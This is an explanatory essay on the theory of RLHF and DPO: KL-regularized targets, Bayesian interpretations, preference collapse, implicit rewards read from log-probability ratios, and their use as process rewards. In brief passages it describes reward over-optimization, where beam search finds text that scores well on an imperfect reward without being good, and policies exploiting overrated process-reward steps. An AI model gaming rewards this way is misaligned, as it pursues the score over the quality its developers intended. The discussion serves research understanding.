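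The training algorithm cannot sample from the target, so it samples from the model and corrects for the difference. Each sample gets the weight P(y)/π(y), where P(y) is the target's unnormalized probability and π(y) is the model's probability. The update raises the sample's log-probability in proportion to this weight, which is large for responses that the model produces too rarely. The update has the form of a policy gradient with P(y)/π(y) as the reward, but it does not maximize expected reward, because the expected value of P(y)/π(y) over the model's samples is the normalizing constant Z for every policy that covers the target.

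If a model can represent the target exactly, both divergences are zero there and the direction makes no difference to the optimum. It matters when the model falls short. Take the two-word responses again, with a target that has two peaks, "red wine" and "blue sky". Suppose the model is so limited that it chooses the second word without seeing the first. The best it can do depends on the divergence:

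| Response | Target | Best forward-KL fit | Best reverse-KL fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| red wine | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| red sky | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| blue wine | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| blue sky | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.001 |

The forward fit covers both peaks, but half its output consists of phrases that the target almost excludes. The reverse fit nearly always produces "red wine" and almost never "blue sky". A mirror-image fit centred on "blue sky" would score equally well, so which of the two training reaches would depend on where it starts.

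Real language models do see the earlier words, and their limitations are subtler. Still, RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, so an imperfectly trained policy could drop a kind of response that the reward rates as highly as the one it kept. We could then infer nothing about the dropped kind's utility from its rarity in the output.

### Does matching a distribution explain the success of RLHF?

Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues compared reward maximization with distribution matching on ten tasks, using GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. Six tasks required every text to have some property:

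- two asked for a particular word, either "amazing", which the original model used in about one text in 10,000, or "WikiLeaks", about one in 100,000
- two asked for words from a list about politics or science
- two asked for positive or negative sentiment.

Two of the other four tasks set proportions, such as a quarter of texts on each of four topics, and two combined a proportion with a strict requirement. The researchers left the reward-maximizing methods out of these four tasks.

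On the first six tasks, plain reward maximization soon satisfied the constraints, but the model moved far from the original and its texts became much less varied. Ziegler and colleagues' KL-penalized method limited how far the model moved, but diversity still fell and training was very unstable. Distributional control kept the model closer to the original and its texts diverse.

Training was also difficult. The original version, with batches of 256 samples, never produced "amazing" in half of its texts. Subtracting Z from every weight reduces the noise in the updates without biasing them, and a version that did this reached half after about a million samples.

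The comparison does not isolate the effect of the divergence's direction, because the methods had different targets. Distributional control aims for every text to contain the word, while a KL-penalized reward of 1 for the word only raises the odds that a text contains it. With β = 0.1, for example, the reward multiplies those odds by about 22,000, which would put "amazing" in 69% of texts and "WikiLeaks" in 18%. One of the measures of success was also the forward divergence from distributional control's target, which is the quantity that distributional control minimizes.

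Korbak and colleagues use results of this kind to make a more general argument, which they call a double dissociation. In neuropsychology, where the term comes from, two functions count as separate if an injury can destroy either one and spare the other. Reinforcement learning degenerates without KL minimization, but KL minimization works well without reinforcement learning, as in distributional control. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes divergence, not because it maximizes reward.

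The first half of the argument drops the penalty, which removes both the pull towards a spread-out distribution and the reference model, so it doesn't show which of them matters. To find out, one would have to minimize the divergence from a target that leaves out the reference model. Another group did this two years later, for a different reason.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, object to the prior. On questions where people legitimately differ, they want the policy to follow the Luce rule with the reward as utility, π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y')). Under this rule, if 70% of people prefer apples and 30% oranges, the model should recommend apples 70% of the time.

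The KL-penalized optimum multiplies these odds by the reference model's. With β = 1 and a reference that gives apples a probability of 90% and oranges 10%, the target gives apples about 95%. If the reference probabilities are swapped, apples drop to 21%, which reverses the majority preference. The reward is perfect in both cases, so better preference data would not help. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, where the reference gives one option a probability near zero and the target does too. They show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same general family doesn't remove the bias.

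They also sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Within a pair, the reference model's relative probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that differences in length explain the extreme probabilities, since longer strings are generally less probable.

That explanation weakens the link with minority opinions. A long answer in favour of oranges is a very improbable string, but so is every other long answer, and the probability that the model recommends oranges is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that do so. Comparing two individual strings can't show that this sum has collapsed. The argument also ignores the effect of β by treating r/β as the true reward. At β = 0.1, a 70–30 preference turns into odds of about 4,800 to 1 even if the reference model favours neither answer.

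To find a remedy, Xiao and colleagues ask which regularizer R(π(y)), added to the reward, would make the Luce distribution optimal. At an optimum, R(π) + πR'(π) must equal −r plus a constant. Under the Luce rule, r is log π plus a constant. Substituting one into the other and differentiating gives

π R''(π) + 2R'(π) + 1/π = 0

The solution is R = −log π, up to terms that don't affect the optimum. Its average over responses is the entropy of the policy, with a coefficient of 1. The same objective is variational inference with a uniform prior over token strings.

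In practice it failed. OPT-1.3B stopped producing human-like text, and its perplexity rose to 2,344, against about 7 under standard RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step.) For Llama-2-7B the difference was much smaller, 7.15 against 5.48. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of possible strings, nearly all of which are meaningless. If one string in 10^60 made sense, sensible text would need a reward about 138 higher than nonsense for the model to produce it even half the time.

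This supplies the case that the double dissociation lacked, since minimizing divergence from a well-defined, spread-out target produced gibberish on one of the two models. Much of RLHF's success seems to come from the reference model. That fits the Bayesian view, in which the prior contains everything the model knows about language, but not the claim that divergence minimization by itself explains the success.

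Xiao and colleagues then reintroduced the reference model as a filter. Responses whose reference probability is above a threshold α get the entropy term, and all others get the usual KL penalty. In theory, the policy then matches the reward model's preferences among the responses above the threshold. On pairs of responses, the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

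These are real improvements on their measure, though considerable mismatch remains. The theorem concerns whole responses, but the filter presumably acted on single tokens, because its thresholds were between 0.1 and 0.5 and no response of ordinary length is that probable. The entropy term did not make the output more varied. In the best OPT-1.3B run, measured entropy was 1.71, compared with 1.85 for standard RLHF, and responses were about twice as long.

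In Bayesian terms, this is a dispute about modelling. Xiao and colleagues see the reference model's influence as a bias, while Korbak and colleagues see it as a prior working as intended. Which description fits depends on whether the reference model's leanings on a given question reflect knowledge or accident, which the formula does not distinguish.

### How literally to take the Bayesian reading

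*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses more careful terms, calling the optimum a Gibbs posterior, the result of a generalized Bayesian update, and exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood. It covers rewards from both human preferences and automatic correctness checks, and treats the losses that practical algorithms optimize as approximations to the KL-regularized objective.

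The caution is justified, because in ordinary Bayesian inference nobody chooses how strong the evidence is. In the example of the inoffensive texts, setting β to 0.1 raises each probability to the tenth power, so the 3-to-1 preference becomes 59,049 to 1. This treats one judge's approval as if ten independent judges had all passed the text.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) takes this reading literally and considers the case where the reward is uncertain. Averaging the likelihood over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of β log E[exp(r/β)]. This is never below the average reward, so uncertainty about a response's reward makes the response more attractive.

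Suppose β is 0.1 and a response is equally likely to have a reward of 0 or −1. Its average reward is −0.5, but its effective reward is −0.07, so the target slightly favours it over a response with a reward known to be −0.1. The soft value of an unfinished response has the same form, but its optimism is reasonable because the policy can steer towards good endings, whereas it can't affect whether the reward model is right. Reward models are least reliable on unusual text, so a literal Bayesian update would favour the responses that the penalty is supposed to discourage.

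Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β. They also say it doesn't explain why, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022, average reward during RLHF rises roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the reference. The target formula partly explains this. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the target's average reward is higher by σ²/β and its divergence from the reference is σ²/(2β²), so the gain is σ√(2 KL). However, this relation compares optima at different values of β, while a training run keeps β fixed and passes through policies that need not be optimal for any β.

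### Representing good responses or pursuing reward

If the Bayesian view is right, a trained model is more like a forecaster than a reward seeker. Its probabilities represent how likely each response is, given that it came from the reference model and counted as good. The reward shaped those probabilities during training, but the finished model need not represent the reward or try to obtain it. In the four-response example, the target distribution gives Ac, the worst response, a probability of one in twelve. A generative model that matches the target will therefore write Ac that often, although doing so would be a mistake for a model trying to maximize reward.

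The same optimum can also be described as the choice of an agent that maximizes expected utility plus an entropy bonus, where the utility is r(y) + β log π_ref(y) and the bonus comes from the KL penalty. The agent favors high-utility responses but sometimes writes Ac because the bonus rewards unpredictability. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly presents RLHF as a control problem.

An appendix to *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* describes how KL-penalized training differs from most reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. KL-penalized training has a target distribution over whole sequences, whereas the usual algorithms define one for each state. Its target also stays fixed during training, while theirs change as their value estimates change. These differences are good reasons to treat the algorithms differently, but they don't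 favour either description of the optimum. The forecaster and the variety-loving agent agree on the probability of every response, so sampling from π* can't distinguish them. Evidence for one description over the other would have to come from how the network computes its probabilities, or from its behaviour where training has not brought it to the optimum.

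## The view that the trained policy contains its own reward function

The formula for the target distribution turns a reward into a policy. It can also be inverted, so any policy, together with a reference model, determines a reward for which that policy is optimal. The 2023 paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", uses the inverted formula to train on human comparisons without a separate reward model. In it, Rafailov and colleagues write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". If they are right, anyone with access to both the trained model and the reference model can work out the trained model's preferences between responses from the two models' probabilities.

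### From the policy back to the reward

Taking the logarithm of the target formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is cheap. One runs both models over the response and adds up the differences in log-probability, token by token. The second term contains the partition function, which nobody can compute for a real vocabulary. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting the expression into σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) therefore removes Z(x):

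P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( β log( π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

This predicts human choices using nothing but two language models. DPO puts the network in training, π, in place of π* and minimizes the negative log-probability of the choices that people actually made:

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

averaged over the dataset. It is the reward-model loss from the InstructGPT pipeline with β log(π/π_ref) in place of r. DPO therefore fits the policy to the comparisons in one stage, and the model writes no text during training.

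The implicit reward is r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response y_w and lowers that of the other response y_l, with a weight of β σ( r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w) ). Training starts from π = π_ref, where both implicit rewards are zero and the sigmoid is one half. Once the preferred response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the other's, the sigmoid is below 0.05 and the pair has almost no further effect. At β = 0.1, a difference of 3 means the odds of the preferred response over the other have grown by a factor of about 10^13. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate.

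### One reward out of many

Adding a function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the target distribution. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put rewards that differ only in this way in the same equivalence class.

The DPO paper's main theorem states that, under mild assumptions, every class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward r gives a reward in the same class, because this term depends only on the prompt. By the inversion, the new reward equals β log(π*/π_ref). DPO therefore loses no generality by restricting rewards to log-ratios.

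In each class, only the member whose partition function is 1 has this form. For a log-ratio reward, the partition function Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x, y)/β) equals Σ_y π(y|x), which is 1. In the four-response example at β = 1, this member is the original reward minus log 3.

Normalization thus gives the implicit reward a zero point, though one with no bearing on quality. An implicit reward of zero means only that training left a response as probable as it was before. Two averages follow directly from the definition of the KL divergence:

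- over responses from the reference model, the average implicit reward is −β KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive
- over responses from the policy itself, it is β KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is never negative.

In the example, the average implicit reward is −0.13 on the reference model's text and 0.10 on the policy's own text. The signs would be the same for any policy that differs from its reference, even if training had made it worse, so this comparison is not evidence of improvement.

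How closely the implicit reward reflects human judgments depends on how the model was trained. DPO fits it to comparisons using the loss used for ordinary reward models, so the result is a reward model with an unusual architecture. After PPO, the implicit reward matches the explicit reward, up to a constant for each prompt, if training reached the target distribution. Otherwise, it is the reward for which the actual policy would have been optimal, which could be quite different from the explicit one.

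In the first experiments, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large to continue film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, and compared methods across 22 runs with different settings. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence from the reference, even when PPO was trained directly on the classifier's scores. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. Human judges preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. DPO's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, on models of at most 6 billion parameters, but the results show that treating a policy as a reward model can train a useful policy.

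### Logits as a Q-function

The derivation of DPO treats a complete response as one action, although the network chooses one token at a time. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation with the text so far as the state s and the next token as the action a. A reward r(s, a) may arrive at any token, and the reward of a response is the sum of the rewards at its tokens.

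Reinforcement-learning researchers use the letter Q for the value of taking an action and then continuing optimally. With the KL penalty included, the optimal Q-function, value and policy satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s+a)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

π*(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β )

Here V is the soft value from the soft Bellman recursion, under a slightly different convention that assigns the reward to the last token and sets V to zero once the response is complete.

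The third equation is a softmax with logits Q/β, so any language model's logits, multiplied by β, can serve as Q. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues prove that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one, a result similar to a later one by Blondel and colleagues. Their proof does not need the discount factor that earlier work on this correspondence required. They conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some token-level reward, though this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The argument applies even to a model that has had no preference training.

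Combining the first and third equations gives the implicit reward of a single token:

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V(s+a) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the reward that the token earns at once plus the change in the value of what can follow. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a quantity an advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the state's overall value. (Strictly, one has to leave the log π_ref term out of Q for this name to fit, and count the KL penalty separately.) In the four-response example, the soft value is 1.10 at the prompt, 0.69 after A and 1.39 after B. The original reward arrives only with the last token, but the implicit reward is spread over both:

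| Response | Original reward | Implicit reward, first token | Implicit reward, second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 0 | −0.41 | −0.69 | −1.10 |
| Ad | 1.10 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Bc | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Bd | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |

Both endings are equally good after B, so B gets all the credit and the second token gets none. The opening A gets a credit of −0.41 even in Ad, because choosing A rules out something better. Dividing the credit for a result among the choices that led to it is called credit assignment. This is hard in most of reinforcement learning, but an exact optimum solves it automatically.

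### Different token rewards, identical preferences

The table contains two token-level rewards for the same target. One pays everything at the end, and the other pays as the prospects change. They are related by potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and define

r'(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s+a) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that r and r' have the same optimal policy. Over a full response, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward changes by Φ at the end minus Φ at the prompt. If Φ is zero for every finished response, this change is −Φ(prompt), which is the same for all responses to that prompt. Every pairwise comparison between those responses therefore has the same predicted outcome under r' as under r. The implicit reward is r' with Φ equal to the soft value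 V.

Suppose students receive 1 point at the end of a mathematics problem for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a teacher wants to reward them for setting up the right equation. If Φ is 0.5 after a correct set-up and zero elsewhere, the set-up immediately adds 0.5 to the score. Finishing correctly from there adds another 0.5, and finishing wrongly subtracts 0.5, so the totals are still 1 and 0. If the teacher gave the 0.5 and never took it back, a wrong answer with a good set-up would outscore a wrong answer with a bad one, which would make this a different reward over responses rather than a reshaped version of the old one.

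Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues use reward shaping to extend the 2023 theorem to tokens. Whatever token-level reward produced the comparisons, some log-ratio β log π(a|s) − β log π_ref(a|s) predicts the same comparisons and has the same optimal policy, provided both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end. They say that DPO always fits an optimal advantage function for some reward, and that the training data determine how close this comes to the true one.

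The theorem also limits how token rewards can be interpreted. People compared complete responses, and infinitely many token rewards agree with those comparisons. The log-ratio is one of them. It rewards each token by how much that token changes the response's prospects, assuming the policy continues optimally. This choice is sensible, but it doesn't come from the labelers' comparisons. The data therefore give less support to "the model prefers this word here" than to "the model prefers this response".

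### Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a different objective for single tokens. After each partial response s, their policy should maximize the expected advantage of the next token, minus β times the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. They compute the advantage as if the reference model would write everything that follows. The solution is

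π(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( Q_ref(s, a)/β ) / Z(s)

where Q_ref(s, a) is the plain average of the reward over the reference model's continuations. So this is not the target of RLHF. It has the same form as the shortcut that steers a model by its expected reward.

There is now a partition function Z(s) for every partial response. Two responses to one prompt pass through different partial responses, so these terms do not cancel as they do in DPO. Zeng and colleagues get around this by subtracting from Q_ref its average over the reference model's next tokens. Z(s) is part of both quantities and drops out. For each token, what remains is

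β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β KL( π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s) )

This is the DPO token reward plus a term that measures how much the two models' next-token distributions differ at that point. The sum of these extra terms over a response is called the sequential KL divergence. The loss is the DPO loss with this sum added to each response's implicit reward.

The change affects the predicted preferences. For the target policy in the four-response example, the DPO formula gives Bc an implicit reward 0.29 above that of Ad, which predicts that people prefer Bc 57% of the time. With the same policy and reference, the formula of Zeng and colleagues gives a gap of 0.14 and a prediction of 54%. The results differ only because the formulas assume that the model optimizes different objectives. Inferring a reward from a policy requires some such assumption, and the reward's scale also depends on the developer's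 choice of β.

The practical motive for the method was to preserve diversity. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model on film reviews with DPO, the sequential divergence grew much faster on the dispreferred responses than on the preferred ones. Their method adds a term that penalizes this imbalance. They report that it balances alignment and diversity better than DPO on the sentiment and dialogue tasks.

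### Two experiments on Reddit summaries

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues tested the token-level reading in two experiments on Pythia 2.8B, an open model they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The model is tiny by 2026 standards, and the experiments are mainly of historical interest.

To examine credit assignment, the researchers took a post by someone who had told an interviewer they expected a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was then offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The correct summary included both facts. The researchers made a second version that changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The wrong salary and the wrong position stood out, while the values of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even though the text before it already contained the first.

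The log-ratio divides out the reference model's probabilities, so the pattern reflects a change that DPO made, not just that "250k" was unlikely. The result is more impressive because the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. But the paper shows only one example, with a few more in an appendix. The researchers did not count how often the lowest-reward token in an edited summary was the one they had edited. They call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

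The other experiment concerned search. Several methods generate better text by exploring many partial responses and using a learned value function to decide which to keep. They look for the tokens that maximize the reward so far, plus β times the reference log-probability, plus the value of the state reached. By the equations above, this sum equals

V(prompt) + β log π*(tokens so far | prompt)

and V(prompt) is the same for all candidates. At the exact optimum, a search for the highest value is therefore a search for the most probable text, and no separate value function is necessary.

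To check this, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses at each step. GPT-4 compared the outputs for 256 held-out prompts with the preferred summaries in the dataset. Five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over one beam, about as much as other researchers had gained with a learned value function. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and win rates fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. They attribute the fall to over-optimization, in which a search finds text that scores well on an imperfect reward without being good, and write that this is what one would expect when searching over a learned reward function.

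One might also expect this result without any reward. The quantity that beam search maximizes includes the reference model's log-probability, and the plotted comparison covers only models trained with DPO. Running the same search on the reference model alone would have shown how much of the gain came from finding more probable text in general. Wider beams could make the output worse for this reason too, since a language model's most probable output is often poor, as Korbak and colleagues noted.

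The paper also connects its equations to a technique sometimes called proxy tuning. One trains a small model on preferences, computes the log-ratio of its probabilities for each token after and before this training, and adds a multiple of that log-ratio to the log-probabilities of a large model not trained on preferences. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues interpret the log-ratio as an advantage function that the small model supplies to the large one. If so, the policy contains a reward that one can extract and use with another model. But the transfer is inexact even in theory. A token's advantage includes the soft value of what follows, which depends on how the small reference model would continue. A large model may be able to finish a difficult argument that the small one would get wrong, and the log-ratio would then undervalue the argument's opening.

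### Log-ratios as feedback on reasoning steps

Since late 2024, implicit token rewards have mainly been used to train models to reason. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, while a process reward model scores every step. Step scores are more informative, but labels for individual steps are expensive. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on outcomes alone and computing the step scores from the log-ratios.

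Their justification is an identity. Let r̂(y) be the implicit reward of a whole response and s a partial one. Averaging over the reference model's ways of completing s,

β log E[ exp( r̂(y)/β ) ] = β log( π(s) / π_ref(s) )

The left-hand side is the soft value of s, and the equation is the earlier formula for prefix probabilities with Z equal to 1. Like any soft value, the log-ratio lies between the average and the maximum reward over the possible endings. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is an advantage over methods that estimate a step's value by sampling continuations. Those methods overestimate the value if they use the best continuation and underestimate it if the sampler misses correct ones.

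The identity holds for any two language models and any training loss, so it guarantees only that the step scores are consistent with the model's own score for the whole response. If that score is wrong, the step scores will be wrong in the same way. Only experiments can show whether the step scores help.

Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and marked each solution right or wrong. They then trained the same model with four losses based on the log-ratio: DPO, KTO, NCA and cross-entropy, which classifies solutions as right or wrong. They tested each trained model as a reward model using best-of-N selection, in which a generator model wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to a problem and the reward model chose the one whose worst step had the highest score. The first column of results below averages over three generators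 and the three values of N. The last column gives the trained model's accuracy when it solved problems itself.

| Training loss | Accuracy when selecting solutions (%) | Accuracy when solving problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| No further training | 45.8 | 45.2 |

A single solution without selection was correct 39.1% of the time on average. A reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling continuations, reached 47.8%. It needed about 39 times as much computation for data and training as the cross-entropy version. The best of six published reward models reached 49.1%. Further training on step labels did not help the DPO version, though the labels were noisy. Judged by usefulness, then, the implicit reward is a real reward function that competes with models built as reward models.

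It is less clear how much of this comes from the log-ratio. The bottom row shows selection by the log-probabilities of the original Llama model, with no reference and no further training, which already achieves more than half of the improvement over a single solution. Yuan and colleagues also found that they could drop the reference model when scoring with the DPO version and lose little or no accuracy. They explain this by noting, correctly, that their proposition still holds for a uniform reference, but a uniform reference defines a different implicit reward. If two different rewards select solutions about equally well, we cannot tell from success at selection which of them the policy contains.

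The last column is harder to reconcile with the view. DPO produced the best judge of solutions but the worst solver, with solving accuracy falling from 45.2% to 25.8%. If these accuracies reflect the probabilities of correct answers, training moved probability from correct solutions to wrong ones. Because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, the formula for sets of responses then implies that, on at least some problems, wrong solutions as a group had a higher soft value under that reward than correct ones. The reward ranked Llama's and Mistral's solutions well, so it must have been high on some bad text that those models seldom produced. This failure bears on whether training reaches the intended target, but it also shows that an implicit reward that works well on other models' responses can be unreliable on the policy's own.

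Later methods try to keep the reward accurate as the policy's text changes. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) uses a separate log-ratio model to reward every token while the policy trains. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward model trains on the policy's latest solutions and whether they were correct, and the policy's updates combine the token rewards with the outcome. Cui and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base and report an average improvement of 15.1% over the supervised fine-tuned model. The final model beat Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on seven reasoning benchmarks with a tenth as much training data.

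That baseline had no reinforcement learning, so the 15.1% includes the effect of ordinary outcome rewards. Because the reward comes from a second network, the result supports using the log-ratio to build reward models, but it isn't evidence that the policy's own log-ratio guides what the policy does. The survey also describes a competing method, PURE, whose designers object to adding up the rewards of future steps. They argue that process rewards are imperfect, so errors accumulate in the sum and the policy learns to exploit steps with undeservedly high scores.

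Two papers apply this view to agents, which use tools and respond to the results. *AgentRM* (2025) trains the log-ratio to match a graded measure of progress on a task, using 16 attempts per task, and takes each action's share of the log-ratio as its process reward. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) skips the reward training and proposes scoring an agent's actions with the log-ratio between a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning and its base model, such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. This is the boldest version of the view because it assumes that ordinary post-training stores a reward in the model without anyone intending it to. A released model has presumably also had supervised training since the base version, and the log-ratio can't separate the effects of that training from those of reinforcement learning.

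The same paper points out that the derivation fails when actions have random results. When a model writes text, the result of appending a token is deterministic, and the intermediate values cancel when the log-ratios are summed over the response. When an agent calls a tool, the result may be random. Each log-ratio then contains the expected value of the next state, but the sum also contains the values of the states that actually occurred, and the two do not cancel. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, which succeeds half the time and earns 1 if it does. Training cannot change the probability of that action, so the log-ratio is zero whether the action succeeds or fails, although the rewards differ by 1. The log-ratio can still be a useful score for the agent's decisions, because it leaves out luck. But it no longer equals the trajectory's reward up to a constant, so the claim that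 the policy determines the reward fails outside pure text.

### Unstable credit and rising self-scores

Training may not settle early on which tokens have the largest implicit rewards. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during DPO training. The ranking of tokens became steadily more like the final ranking, but the overlap in the top fifth remained limited. In a separate run, where the method learned how much credit to give each token, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance. This instability doesn't contradict the theory, which describes only the optimum, and token rewards can shift a great deal while the totals for whole responses stay the same. But it makes it risky to interpret the tokens with the largest rewards at one checkpoint as the model's considered priorities. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization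 for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that token-level implicit rewards often generalize poorly, and *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) calls for making them more faithful as judgments of individual steps.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, found a case where the implicit reward and real quality moved in opposite directions. They trained ten open models to translate questions into SQL database queries. DPO lowered accuracy for six of the models when the training examples contained only the final query, but raised it for all ten when the examples also included written reasoning.

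Liu and colleagues examined one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, more closely. At the end of each pass through the data, they sampled the model's outputs and averaged their implicit reward. Without reasoning in the examples, accuracy rose and then fell while the average implicit reward kept rising. By the end of DPO, 19.6% of the queries would not run, up from 2.0%. With reasoning, the implicit reward levelled off at about the same time as accuracy. They interpret the continued rise as the model mistakenly believing that its outputs were improving, and the levelling off as a sign that it could recognize when they were not.

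The definition of the implicit reward allows a simpler explanation. Its average over a policy's own responses equals β KL(π ‖ π_ref) for any policy. The first curve climbed because the model kept moving away from its reference, and the second levelled off because the model had nearly stopped moving, so neither curve measures quality. A single query that would not run is better evidence that the reward itself had gone wrong. One incorrect token in that query had an exceptionally high implicit reward, and the token did not occur in the training data, so no comparison had tested it.

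## The view that the utility is only a redescription of the policy

The inverted formula turns any policy into a reward for which that policy is optimal. On the deflationary view, because this works for every policy, the implicit reward is just the policy in a different notation, and saying that a model has a sequence-level utility adds nothing to a list of its probabilities. The arguments for this view come mostly from older work on inferring the goals of people and AI agents. Most of that work doesn't discuss RLHF, so applying it there is an inference.

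### Every policy is optimal for something

Putting a policy's implicit reward into the target formula returns the policy itself, because π_ref(y) × π(y)/π_ref(y) = π(y). This holds for any policy that gives every response a positive probability, whether the policy came from RLHF, a bug, or random weights. Each of these policies is the exact optimum for its own implicit reward, so having a utility doesn't distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

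The faulty shortcut in the four-response example, which reweights only the last token, is optimal in this sense too. With β = 1, its implicit reward is as follows:

| Response | Probability | Probability ÷ reference | Intended reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ac | 1/8 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Ad | 3/8 | 1.5 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Bc | 1/4 | 1 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Bd | 1/4 | 1 | 1.39 | 0 |

If we compute the objective with the intended reward, this policy scores 1.04, below the target's 1.10. With the implicit reward in the last column, the policy scores 0, the maximum, and the target scores −0.06.

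The last column equals the intended reward minus the soft value of the first token (0.69 after A, 1.39 after B), so it can sensibly be interpreted as favouring responses that are good compared with others that share their first token. Someone who saw only the finished policy could describe it as a competent agent with slightly unusual preferences.

So a model that misses the intended target still has a utility, though a different one. Evidence that PPO stops short of π* counts against the claim that the model has the reward model's utility, but no evidence could count against the claim that it has some utility.

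### What the policy leaves open

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues state their theorem for a given reference policy and a given β. Both conditions matter.

The policy and the reference determine only the ratio r̂/β. For the policy in the table, Ad's implicit reward is 0.41 above Bc's at β = 1, so under the Bradley-Terry model, people with this utility would choose Ad over Bc 60% of the time. At β = 0.1 they would choose it 51% of the time, and at β = 10, 98%. The ranking stays the same, but the strength of the preference can't be determined without β. The developer knows the training β, but someone with only the two released checkpoints usually doesn't, and there is no such value if training had no KL penalty.

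The choice of reference is a bigger problem because it can change the ranking. Suppose the reference gives Ad a probability of 1/2 and the other three responses 1/6 each. The same policy then has a ratio of 0.75 for each A response and 1.5 for each B response. Ad ranked first before and is now tied for last, although the policy's probabilities haven't changed.

If the reference can be chosen freely, any policy π is optimal for any reward r, because one can set π_ref proportional to π exp(−r/β). The natural reference is the model that training penalized the policy for moving away from, but modern training has several stages, each with its own starting point. One can also define a reward without a reference. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) defines a "local" reward model as the sum of a policy's own log-probabilities over a response. This reward, too, corresponds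 one to one with the policy, but it ranks responses by how probable they are.

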